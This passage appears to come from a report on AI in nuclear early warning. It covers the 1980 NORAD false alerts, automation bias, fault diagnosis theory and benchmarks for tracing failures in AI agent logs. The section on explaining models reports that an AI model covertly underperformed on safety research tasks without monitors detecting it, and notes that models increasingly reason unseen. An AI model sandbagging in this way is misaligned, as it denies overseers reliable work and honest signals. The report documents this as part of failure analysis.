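In a crisis, an alarm from two poorly separated sensors can therefore look as convincing as one from two independent sensors in peacetime. But nobody can measure p, and officers who expect an attack may set it too high. They may also count the same evidence twice if the intelligence report that alarmed them drew on data from the sensor they are now judging.

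The same method shows how much to infer when a sensor detects nothing. Suppose the probability of an attack is again 1 in 100,000 and the satellite alone gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. In 10 million nights it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 100 true ones, so about 1% of alarms would be real. Now suppose the radar, which detects 99% of real attacks, shows nothing. If the radar is healthy and the missiles should be in view, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 0.01%. If there is an even chance that the radar is out of order, it falls only to about 0.5%. If the missiles would still be below the radar's horizon, it stays at 1%. If a call to the radar site then confirms that a radar in doubt is working, and the missiles should be in view, the estimate falls fiftyfold, from 0.5% to 0.01%, without any new observation of the sky.

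### Whether AI would improve early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning mainly want to give people more time. In a public debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that the United States should use any software that can classify an object or calculate its path faster, because every minute saved on assessment leaves another minute for the decision. The 1979 case partly supports her argument. Six minutes was quick for a conference, but it would have used up much of the warning time for missiles launched from nearby submarines.

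AI might also make warnings more accurate. Agahi suggests that a model could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or find patterns in sensor readings that indicate a malfunction. A model might also detect a faint launch that a fixed threshold would miss. Detecting malfunctions seems more promising, because sensors run every day and provide plenty of examples of normal behaviour and harmless alarms.

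Nuclear attacks provide no such examples. Paul Scharre, Mineiro's opponent in the debate, argued that an AI model is effectively blind to situations outside its training data and should be expected to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. This objection is weaker for detecting launches than for interpreting them, because missile tests and conventional wars supply real launches. American satellites reportedly detected every Scud that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. But deciding whether a launch is part of a nuclear attack requires political and military context, which Agahi also thinks AI systems may lack.

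Forden thinks that in September 1983 the sun, the satellite and the missile fields may have lined up that way for the first time since the system began operating. If so, a model trained on earlier recordings would have had no example of the reflection and might have rated it a likely launch. Petrov could draw on a belief about how wars start, which was not in any infrared recording. This single case is little evidence of how often people would do better than a model.

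Critics also worry that nobody can check a model's reasoning in time. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that people can't be certain an AI system's assessment is correct, because they don't normally know how the system reaches its conclusions. The problem is worse if the software delivers a conclusion in seconds but an officer needs ten minutes to verify it.

A less obvious drawback of AI is that it can make infrared and radar warnings less independent. A model that processes both kinds of data may make related mistakes in both, so a double alarm would be weaker evidence of a launch. The case for AI is therefore strongest for monitoring equipment and alerting an officer to disagreements between sources, and weakest for merging every source into a single verdict.

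### Automation bias

American officials answer most of these concerns by promising that a human will decide. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this gives limited protection. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for those working without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

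Professional experience did not remove the problem. In a related study with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) displayed a false engine-fire message while the other instruments showed no fire. The pilots shut down the engine anyway. Some later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared, so an officer's memory of a false warning may also be unreliable. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

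In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust it, and over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short familiarisation course could make officers worse at judging a model than no course, although the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

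None of these experiments involved missile-warning crews, so their percentages can't be applied directly to a warning centre. But they do suggest that low assumed error rates are optimistic. The event tree for hallucinated threat data used an assumed rate of 1 bad warning in 50 missed by operators, which gave one false strike recommendation every 5,000 years on average. If operators instead accepted two thirds of the bad warnings, as the students did, the result would be one every 150 years.

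Over-trust can also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack. Warning crews see harmless alarms every week, so a model that labels nearly every alarm harmless will almost always be right. Scharre's concern about good peacetime performance applies here too, because officers may stop checking the model's answers after a long record of correct ones, just before conditions change.

Petrov's case shows that rules can also keep a human supervisor from correcting a machine. The rules told Petrov to rely on the computer, and he believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

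### What an officer needs in order to doubt a summary

Suppose the language model in the example chain writes that two missiles are approaching and that independent sources confirm the launch. The officer can't test that sentence without seeing what lies beneath it. A more useful display would read:

- Infrared satellite: two heat sources, first seen at 02:10. Sensor working normally.
- Detection model: rocket plume 0.55, gas fire 0.41. A gas field lies 3 km away.
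- Radar: working normally. A missile should have been in view since 02:16. No track.
- Intelligence report: based on the same satellite detection, so not a separate source.
- Time now: 02:18. Shortest time to impact if real: 17 minutes.

The radar line would change the officer's mind the most. It combines the three facts that made the silence meaningful in 1979: the sensor works, it should have seen the missile, and it has not. The second line restores the uncertainty that was lost when the detection model passed on a single label, and the fourth line prevents double counting.

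The software behind this display could make the same mistake in every line, so the officer also needs a sensor feed that bypasses both the fusion model and the language model, and a telephone line to the people at the radar. SAC adopted a similar check after the June 1980 alerts. Its duty officer had previously alerted the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, but under most conditions now had to compare the sensors' direct reports with NORAD's first.

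Direct data helps only if the officer can read it. The satellites in the example chain measure brightness over a wide region, and few people could interpret those measurements in two minutes without software. A simple fixed program that marks the brightest points would be less accurate than the detection model, but it would probably make different errors. Crews would also need regular practice with the program, including exercises in which the AI summary is wrong, because an officer who has never disagreed with the model is unlikely to do so during an attack warning.

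## Working out which component is faulty

A false warning can come back if nobody removes its cause. On 3 June 1980 and again on 6 June, the same fault made American command posts display false missile attacks. By mid-June investigators suspected a single electronic part, and declassified records show in some detail how they found it.

### The false alerts of June 1980

NORAD's warning system contained 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to GAO. On 28 May, about a week before the alerts, false missile counts appeared at two command posts for about six seconds. Nobody took any action except to begin a technical investigation. Defense Secretary Brown gave Carter the numbers for all three days in a memo of 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

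| Date | SAC | Pentagon command centre | Alternate centre in Maryland | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | none | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

For the first 12 minutes on 3 June, only SAC's screen showed missiles. When the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles, it indicated that all of them had already landed. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the counts differed between posts.

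NORAD's screens stayed clear because the data reached them by another route. Its crew were best qualified to judge the warning, but they couldn't see what their equipment was sending to the other posts. A day after the first alert, the cause was still unknown. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that the two computer systems were connected but had apparently not behaved alike.

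NORAD staff then analysed the recorded data and installed a "software trap" to recognise a repeat of the error. They also put the computers back into the configuration of 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error and isolate its source. Changing the equipment might have removed the fault before anyone had located it. Restoring the configuration helped the diagnosis but also caused a second alert. NORAD had to do this on the system supplying live warnings, since its separate test facility didn't begin operating until 29 September.

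On 6 June the false counts returned, and the trap did not immediately recognise them. SAC sent its bomber crews to start their engines for the second time in four days. The false indications went on for 14 minutes, according to Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. (GAO lists a threat assessment conference for 6 June. This is probably a mistake, because Hart and Goldwater list none that day and Budura records only a lower-level conference, which ended after two minutes.)

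The recurrence gave the engineers three events to compare. In all three, NORAD had been running the same computer configuration, large missile counts had appeared suddenly, and different posts had received different numbers at different times. The evidence pointed to the minicomputer that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other posts, including the filler messages that tested the lines. The filler messages had zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent integrated circuit inside the minicomputer had been replacing some of the zeros with 2s, and the posts and parts of the message it affected varied at random.

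The engineers were less certain than this account suggests. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The National Security Archive notes that this seems to conflict with the Senate report, in which NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June, but later attempts may have failed. Four analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause. In August Brown wrote in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) that the investigators were "all but convinced" that the circuit was at fault but still did not know the physical cause of its failure.

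Stray 2s explain most of the counts, but not all. They can turn zeros into 2, 200, 220, 2,000 or 2,020, but not into the 9,000 of 28 May or the 6 that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. Neither Hart and Goldwater nor Brown's memos of June and August explain those two numbers. NORAD could still act on the diagnosis, because it identified which equipment to stop using.

### Changing the message checks

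In his August memo, Brown named two contributors besides the circuit. The software was too weak at detecting errors, and NORAD could not monitor its outgoing messages. Brown thought correcting any one of the three beforehand would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner. Replacing the chip alone would have been a poor remedy, because the system had 552 circuit boards of broadly similar design, built to commercial rather than military standards, and NORAD could not replace them quickly.

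An error check is an extra value that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the values differ. NORAD's computers removed and restored these checks as messages moved through the system. If a machine corrupts a message while it has no check attached, the next machine calculates a new check from the corrupted version, and the receiver accepts the message because the values match.

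After the alerts, NORAD kept the checks on at all times, but simple checks can still miss errors when several occur together. A parity bit records only whether the number of 1s in a message is odd or even. In the usual digital codes, changing a 0 to a 2 flips one bit. A single parity bit for the whole message would therefore catch 200 in place of 000 but miss 220, because two bits have changed. Brown wanted a stronger method, the cyclic redundancy check, even though installing it would keep the main system out of full service for another three months. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed value under special rules of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The method catches any burst of errors no longer than the remainder and nearly all longer ones.

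NORAD also replaced the line-test message with one that had no space for missile counts, so a stray digit could no longer look like an attack. New programs compared each finished message with the data used to create it. An alarm sounded at NORAD whenever it sent a real warning message, and NORAD's commander had to release every such message. Air Force technicians traced more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires, and found mistakes in the wiring and its documentation.

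### Comparing behaviour with a specification

Those documents matter because an engineer can call a component faulty only by comparing what it did with what it should have done. Reiter (1987) turned this comparison into a general method in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. The method needs a list of the components, a description of how they behave when healthy, and an observation of what the system did. It doesn't need a record of past failures, which is an advantage for a warning network that has had few failures.

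Let SD be the system description, OBS the observation, and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a smallest set of components Δ for which the following statements do not contradict one another:

SD, OBS, AB(c) for every c in Δ, and not-AB(c) for every other component

To find the diagnoses, the engineer first looks for conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be healthy given the observation. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the smallest sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set, where "smallest" means that no member can be left out.

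Suppose that no missile is in flight, but the written summary in the example chain reports two. The options tool shows a countdown for one missile, which it calculates directly from the fusion model's estimate. If the sensor, detection model, fusion model and language model were all healthy, the summary would report no missiles, so these four form a conflict set. The sensor, detection model, fusion model and options tool form another, because of the countdown. The list of explanations changes as the engineer looks further inside the chain:

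| What the engineer has examined | Smallest explanations |
|---|---|
| Only the officer's screen | Sensor alone; detection model alone; fusion model alone; language model and options tool together |
| Also the estimate, which contains one missile | Language model, plus the sensor, the detection model or the fusion model |
| Also the detection, a plume scored at 0.55 | Language model, plus the sensor or the detection model |
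| Also a second satellite, which recorded the same heat | Language model and detection model |

Opening the estimate proves that the language model is faulty, because it turned one missile into two. It also rules out the options tool, whose countdown matches the estimate. The third row rules out the fusion model, because its rule is to accept any detection above 0.5. If an engineer repaired the language model and stopped there, the false missile would remain.

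The method also shows why the three different counts on 6 June were so useful. NORAD's transmitter and SAC's receiving equipment could not both be working properly, and the same was true of the transmitter and the equipment at each of the other two posts. Either the transmitter was faulty, or the equipment at all three posts was. Reiter's rule keeps both explanations, because neither includes a component it doesn't need. But if each piece of equipment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others, a fault in the transmitter alone would be about a million times as likely as three faults together.

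A malfunction in a small system can also have several explanations. Reiter gives the example of a circuit of five logic gates that adds binary digits and gets both digits of the answer wrong. The cause could be one particular gate or either of two pairs of gates. A network of 250 systems has about 10⁷⁵ possible combinations of faulty systems, which is too many to test, so engineers can use conflict sets to avoid testing each one. Even with conflict sets, if the system's description uses full first-order logic, no procedure can always determine whether it contradicts the observation. Digital circuits are simple enough to avoid this problem.

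### Components that test one another

When nobody can compare every component with a specification, the components may be able to test one another, but a faulty component may also be a faulty tester. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, assumed that a healthy component always tests another correctly, while a faulty component's result may be right or wrong. Someone outside the system then collects all the results and tries to identify every faulty component, knowing only that there are at most t of them.

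If up to t components may be faulty, identifying them from the tests they run on one another requires at least 2t + 1 components. Suppose there are four, A, B, C and D, and up to two may be faulty. A and B pass each other and fail C and D, while C and D pass each other and fail A and B. Either pair could be faulty, and further tests among the four can't settle which. With five components, at least three are healthy. If every component tests every other, those three all pass one another. Any three that do so must all be healthy, because at least one of them is healthy and would fail a faulty one.

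If up to t components may be faulty, each component must also be tested by at least t others. Suppose up to two may be faulty and only A tests E. If A is faulty, its verdict is useless, and E could be either healthy or the second fault. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) showed that these two conditions are sufficient as long as no two components test each other. Five components can meet them for two faults if they are arranged in a circle and each tests the next two, which takes ten tests. Five components cannot guarantee to identify more than two faults, however many tests they run.

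Fewer tests are enough if the engineer can repair one component at a time. Suppose the five components stand in a circle and each tests only the next one. E reports that A is faulty, A reports that B is faulty, and all the other verdicts are passes. A may be the only faulty component, in which case its verdict on B is wrong, or A and B may both be faulty. A is faulty in either case, so the engineer can replace it and run the tests again. Preparata and colleagues call this sequential diagnosis. It halves the number of tests here, but the second round has to wait for a replacement, which may take too long during a missile warning.

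In June 1980 nothing at NORAD tested the transmitter's output. Every component needs at least one tester, even in a system designed to diagnose only a single fault. NORAD later added the missing test by installing alarms on its outgoing lines.

### Agreement without identification

People at several command posts may have to settle on one version of events before anyone has found the fault. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). One participant sends a value to the others, who then compare what they received. Any faulty participant, including the sender, may send anything, including different things to different participants. The healthy receivers must all settle on the same value, and if the sender is healthy, that must be the value it sent.

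With unsigned messages, reaching agreement takes at least 3m + 1 participants if up to m are faulty. Three participants are too few to cope with one fault. Suppose the first receiver gets "attack" from the sender, and the second receiver reports that it got "no attack". The first receiver can't tell whether the sender sent them different values or the second receiver is misreporting. A fourth participant provides a third report and therefore a majority. If the messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, a participant can't misreport what another one sent, and the 3m + 1 limit no longer applies.

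Command posts that compare the messages they received can sometimes identify a faulty component, but sometimes they can only outvote it. NORAD and the three other command posts made four participants, enough to cope with one fault. Early on 3 June, SAC received a count of 200 and the other two posts received none. By comparing what they had received, all three could have settled on "no missiles" by majority, but they could not have told whether the fault was in NORAD's transmitter or in SAC's equipment. On 6 June, the three posts received 2,000, 6 and 2,020. If there was only one fault, it had to be on NORAD's side, because a working sender would have given at least two working receivers the same number.

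The posts can also agree on a false value. If a satellite mistakes sunlight for a launch and sends the same report to all four posts, they will agree that a launch happened.

Identifying two faulty components takes five in total, whereas reaching agreement despite two takes seven. Identification takes fewer, though it seems the harder task, because Preparata and colleagues assume more. In their model, healthy components can examine one another directly and never make a mistake, and a trusted outsider reads all the verdicts. In Lamport, Shostak and Pease's model, participants have only one another's messages to rely on.

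### Whether AI components meet the conditions

The transmitter in 1980 had an unusually clear specification: when there was no attack, its messages should have contained only zeros, so anyone who saw a 2 knew that something was wrong. A language model can summarise the same estimate in thousands of acceptable ways, too many to list. A detection model's specification is usually an error rate, such as labelling 99 images out of 100 correctly, and one wrong label is compatible with that rate. Reiter's method would then find no conflict and return the empty set as its diagnosis, meaning that no component is faulty. It would give the same answer for the loop in which two models keep raising each other's estimates while both follow their rules, unless someone had also specified how the pair should behave.

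Designers can partly meet this condition by specifying narrow properties. For example, software can check that a summary gives the same number of missiles as the estimate, or that every time and place in the summary also appears in the estimate. It's much harder to specify how strongly a summary should word a doubtful detection. Reiter's method still works with an incomplete description, but it finds fewer conflicts and so leaves more components that could be faulty.

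NORAD's attempt to reproduce the error also depended on the same configuration failing again. Runs of an AI network vary, partly because many language models generate some of their words at random. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, an engineer needs 299 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Designers can reduce the variation by fixing the random choices and saving the inputs, the model version and the contents of memory, although small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can still change the result. Saving each component's output during the original run is more reliable, because the engineer can then work down the list of suspects, as in the example chain, without reproducing the failure.

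Intermittent faults cause a related difficulty, because the mutual-testing results assume that a component stays either healthy or faulty throughout the tests. If a detection model passes one test at 02:10 and fails another at 02:12, the verdicts contradict each other even though both testers were right. Some faults in AI models only appear to be intermittent. A model that always mistakes a certain kind of gas fire for a plume will fail on the few days when such a fire burns, but engineers can reproduce the failure at will with a saved image of the fire. The 1980 chip was harder to test because nobody knew what condition made it fail. A cyclic redundancy check suits that kind of fault because it examines every message and can catch an error as it occurs. However, it only protects data that should arrive unchanged, so it can't show whether a summary is faithful to an estimate.

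AI components are also imperfect testers. Suppose five healthy models test one another in the ten-test arrangement and each verdict is right 95% of the time. All ten verdicts will be right in only about 60% of rounds (0.95¹⁰), so in the other 40% at least one healthy model will fail a test. Some components cannot judge others at all. An options tool, for example, cannot tell whether an infrared sensor is working. Designers can make testing more dependable by giving each model recorded cases with known answers, and by using simple fixed programs to check any property that is simple enough.

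The last condition is the limit on the number of faults, which nobody can measure in advance. Five components can expose two faults only if there are no more than two, and models adapted from the same base model may all be faulty together. Suppose each base model has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes every component built on it faulty, and that there are no other faults. The probability that more than two of the five are faulty depends on how the designers spread them:

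| Base models behind the five components | Probability of more than two faults |
|---|---|
| Five different ones | 0.9% |
| Three, serving two, two and one | 2.8% |
| Three, serving three, one and one | 10% |
| One | 10% |

In this example, three components share one base model, and the other two provide no protection against exceeding the limit. The designers could move one of the three to another base model. They could also add two components from other base models, because seven components can expose three faults if at least three others test each one.

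## Tracing failures through the logs of AI agents

A language model rarely has an exact specification, so an engineer who suspects that one has malfunctioned usually starts with the log of what it did. In a network of agents, that log can run to thousands of lines, and nothing in it marks where the error occurred. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how well AI models can find the cause of a failure from such logs.

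### Which step counts as the cause

The task is narrow. A person or program receives the trace of a failed run and must name one agent and one step. Most later work uses the definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ be the original run. Now correct the action at step t, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the result τ′. The mistake at step t is a decisive error if:

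Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

In other words, correcting a decisive error would have prevented the failure. If several mistakes meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

Suppose a gas fire is burning and no missile is in flight. The detection model in the example chain labels the fire a plume. The fusion model should take into account that a working radar has no track, but it reports a probable launch. The language model writes that independent sources confirm the launch, and the officer calls a threat conference. Correcting either the detection or the fusion model's estimate would have prevented the conference. Correcting the summary might have too, if the officer would have waited after reading "one unconfirmed detection". The rule selects the detection model only because it came first. *ReCast* (2026), which uses a similar definition, warns that the steps not selected may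 still contain errors.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure became inevitable. Failure isn't considered inevitable while a later component still has the job of catching the mistake. If the fusion model is supposed to check detections against the radar, the decisive step is therefore the fusion model's, whereas Cemri and colleagues' rule selects the earlier step. In a warning centre, Chen and colleagues' rule could move the decisive step to the duty officer, whose job is also to check. An engineer choosing what to repair would want to know both the first mistake and the missed check.

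Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose the detection model mistakes a gas fire for a launch in one region, then sunlit cloud for a launch in another, and either detection alone would trigger a conference. *ReCast* defines the cause by rerunning the system from the corrected step. Correcting either detection leaves the other to trigger the conference, so neither step is decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the later steps are corrected too, which makes the first detection decisive.

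*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The engineer considers every order in which the steps could be corrected and averages the difference each correction makes. In this example, the first correction changes nothing and the second prevents the conference, regardless of their order, so each detection receives half of the responsibility.

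### The first measurements

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams in a dataset called Who&When. The agents were answering practical questions with tools such as web browsers. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their runs had at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and the longest had 130 steps.

Three experts labelled the runs. The work took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run, partly because they had to revisit websites to check whether a page lacked the information or the agent had missed it. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

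GPT-4o then did the task in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct. Reading step by step worked best for naming the step, but averaged only 14.2% correct, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in finding the exact step.

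The methods did better on less exact questions. When the model read the whole log of a Magentic-One run, its answer was within five steps of the correct one 43.1% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the agent most often at fault across the Magentic-One runs. A military force could use such a tool to find the weakest component from hundreds of minor failures, but serious false missile warnings are too rare to pool in this way.

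*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that models seemed so poor at this task largely because earlier benchmarks accepted only one root cause per failure, although many failures have several plausible ones. The experts' doubts support this criticism. But an engineer who can disconnect only one component still has to rank the plausible causes.

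### Progress during 2026

One reason for the low scores was that the Who&When logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases nobody could reliably find the cause from those logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has complete traces of 220 failed runs from three systems and the software needed to rerun them. With only the agents' outputs, an AI investigator named the right component in about 54% of cases and the right step in about 17%. Letting it search the full trace raised those scores to 65.9% and 30.3%. Letting it also rerun the system from suspected steps raised them slightly further, to 66.7% and 33.3%.

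Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The investigator found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. This is a concern for the example chain, where a wrong detection at the second link may matter most.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small neural network specifically to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. The network treats each run as a graph, learns from what came before a step separately from what came after, and then takes account of how the agent behaved elsewhere in the run. After training on other runs from the TracerTraj collection, ASCon identified the right agent in 81% of 790 test runs and the right step in 63%. On Who&When, without further training, its accuracy fell to 46% for agents and 20% for steps. But when the researchers gave ASCon's predictions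 to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22% to 43%.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. The method then works forward again, marking where each error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress. The method uses these results to shortlist at most four steps, and a language model judges which of them, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. It found the right step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50% of the others. Without the candidates found by tracing errors, accuracy on the Magentic-One runs fell to 1.7%.

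| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best simple methods (Zhang and colleagues) | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeepSeek-V4-Pro advised by ASCon (Jiang and colleagues) | 184 | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Who&When, error-propagation method (Liao and colleagues) | 184 | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| TraceElephant, full traces and reruns (Chen and colleagues) | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
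| TracerTraj, ASCon (Jiang and colleagues) | 790 | 81.0% | 63.3% |

Only the three Who&When rows cover the same runs, and the first of them averages its results differently. TraceElephant defines the decisive step differently. Its investigator also knew the correct answer to the original task, and without that answer its scores fell to 60.6% and 27.6%. Liao and colleagues withheld the answer. On TracerTraj, ASCon had the advantage of training on similar runs. The 63% is therefore not evidence that ASCon's method is better than the one that scored 44.6%. The drop in ASCon's score on Who&When is a better guide to how it would perform on an unfamiliar network.

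None of these results came from the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Liao and colleagues obtained their best figures with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might do considerably better, although GPT-4o outperformed three newer models in their tests with the same method.

Language models have also struggled to diagnose failures in large computer systems. *OpenRCA* (Xu et al., 2025) tested them on 335 failures from three business software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The best combination, Claude 3.5 with an agent built for the purpose, solved 11.3%. That model is long out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now. But the records of command networks are also far too large to read in full, so an AI investigator still has to choose where to look.

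An AI investigator with around 45% accuracy would usually point a warning officer to the wrong step. It would be more useful to an engineer, who can look there first and then check the answer. The engineer needs to check because many of these tools never test their own conclusions. The AI judges in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) and in the work of Liao and colleagues read the log and estimate whether a correction would have helped, without making the correction and running the system again.

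### What the records can prove

A complete trace shows what passed between components and in what order. Chen and colleagues keep the component's full input, output and exchanges with outside tools for each step, and the instructions, settings and program code for each run. In the example chain, such a trace would show whether the language model dropped "probable" from "probable launch" or never received the word, but it would not explain why the model dropped it.

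Provenance records link a piece of information to its origin, so they would show that the fusion model counted the satellite detection three times. But they can't show that the original measurement was correct, or that a model used everything listed as a source. If a language model receives a radar report and an intelligence summary, the record will normally list both, even if the model didn't use the radar report.

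To find out what a model used, an engineer has to change something and run the case again. In the simpler form of replay, the engineer feeds a component its recorded input and compares the new output with the old. This can show, without running the rest of the network, that the fusion model reliably turns a certain set of reports into "probable launch". In the other form, the engineer corrects one step and reruns everything after it, which directly tests the decisive-error definition.

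The second form can soon require data that the recording doesn't contain. For example, if the engineer changes the detection from "plume" to "uncertain", the fusion model may request a second look from a radar, which it never did on the night. The archive contains no radar response to that request, so the engineer has to invent one, and the outcome may depend on what they invent. TraceElephant largely avoids this problem because its agents work on tasks that researchers can run again, whereas nobody can repeat a satellite pass from last month.

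Reruns also vary by chance, so a single successful one proves little. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore repeats a chosen step many times and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Each repeat also regenerates all the later steps, so an early step can be credited with a change that happened by chance in a later one. The tool includes a rule to distinguish the two effects. Its developers validated it on artificial cases with known causes, which is a reasonable start, but real failures are harder to diagnose.

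An agent's memory needs separate tests because the error may have occurred in an earlier run. In the example from 02:00, the fusion model stored the entry "launcher deployed" after seeing an empty shelter, then used that entry as evidence at 08:00. An engineer can replay the 08:00 case 20 times with the entry and 20 times without it, holding everything else fixed. Suppose false warnings appear in nine runs with the entry and two without it. If the entry had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the entry probably contributed. Something else can also cause false warnings, since two appeared without the entry.

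Such a test can't establish that the entry was false, because a correct entry about a real launcher would also have raised the estimate. To check the entry, someone has to trace it back to the image of the shelter and look at the image. Even if the test shows no difference, the memory may have affected the estimate, because the model may have stored the same conclusion in two places, with either copy enough to raise the estimate. The engineer can address this by restoring the whole memory to an earlier date and then adding the later entries back in groups.

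### Explaining the model itself

Once replay has narrowed the search to one model, investigators still need to find out why it behaved as it did. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which describes a fault in its GPT-6 Astra model that the company could measure but not fully explain. On matched tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the description presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as capabilities research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its monitors did not flag the behaviour. In most of the sessions where staff first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

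OpenAI had access to the model, its training history and earlier versions, which is more than a military investigator is likely to get. It found that the gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the investigators mainly suspected an automated grader that scored the behaviour somewhat too highly and a set of training examples. When they subtracted the changes that those examples had made to the model's internal values, the gap disappeared. Other experiments did not show that the examples alone could explain the behaviour, and the exact cause remained unknown. If changing one part of a system removes a symptom, that part can affect the symptom, but the fault may have started elsewhere.

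Interpretability researchers try to explain such behaviour from a model's internal activity. Anthropic's team long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team has turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change of direction a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

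Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron signals examined in one language model have a single main function, which would make networks much easier to read than most researchers had thought. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. An investigator would still have to work out how many of those signals combined to produce the word "confirm" in one summary.

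Lindsey also says this work has become urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than its predecessors. Even a complete trace of what a model read and wrote may therefore contain less of the explanation for a failure than it used to.

An engineer can sometimes fix a fault without knowing its cause. In 1980 NORAD stopped using the suspected circuit without learning what had made it fail, and a replacement chip of the same type would probably have worked. But a second copy of a faulty language model has the same parameters and will tend to make the same mistake, so the engineer has to substitute a different model or go back to a version from before the fault, and then test whether the failure stops.

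### Differences in a command network

In the benchmarks, exactly one agent acts at each step, so "the earliest step" always has a clear meaning. In a command network, a radar, a detection model and an analyst may all be working at once. If their clocks differ by two seconds, the log may put an effect before its cause. Investigators then have to order events by what each component had received, which again requires complete records of the inputs.

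The benchmarks also restrict who or what can be at fault. *ReCast* considers only the actions of AI models. In the example chain, that would exclude a damaged sensor, an officer who entered the wrong setting, and the analyst who passed on a machine-written summary under their own name. The researchers also know that every run they examine has failed, whereas a warning centre may have to start looking for a fault before anyone knows whether the warning is wrong.

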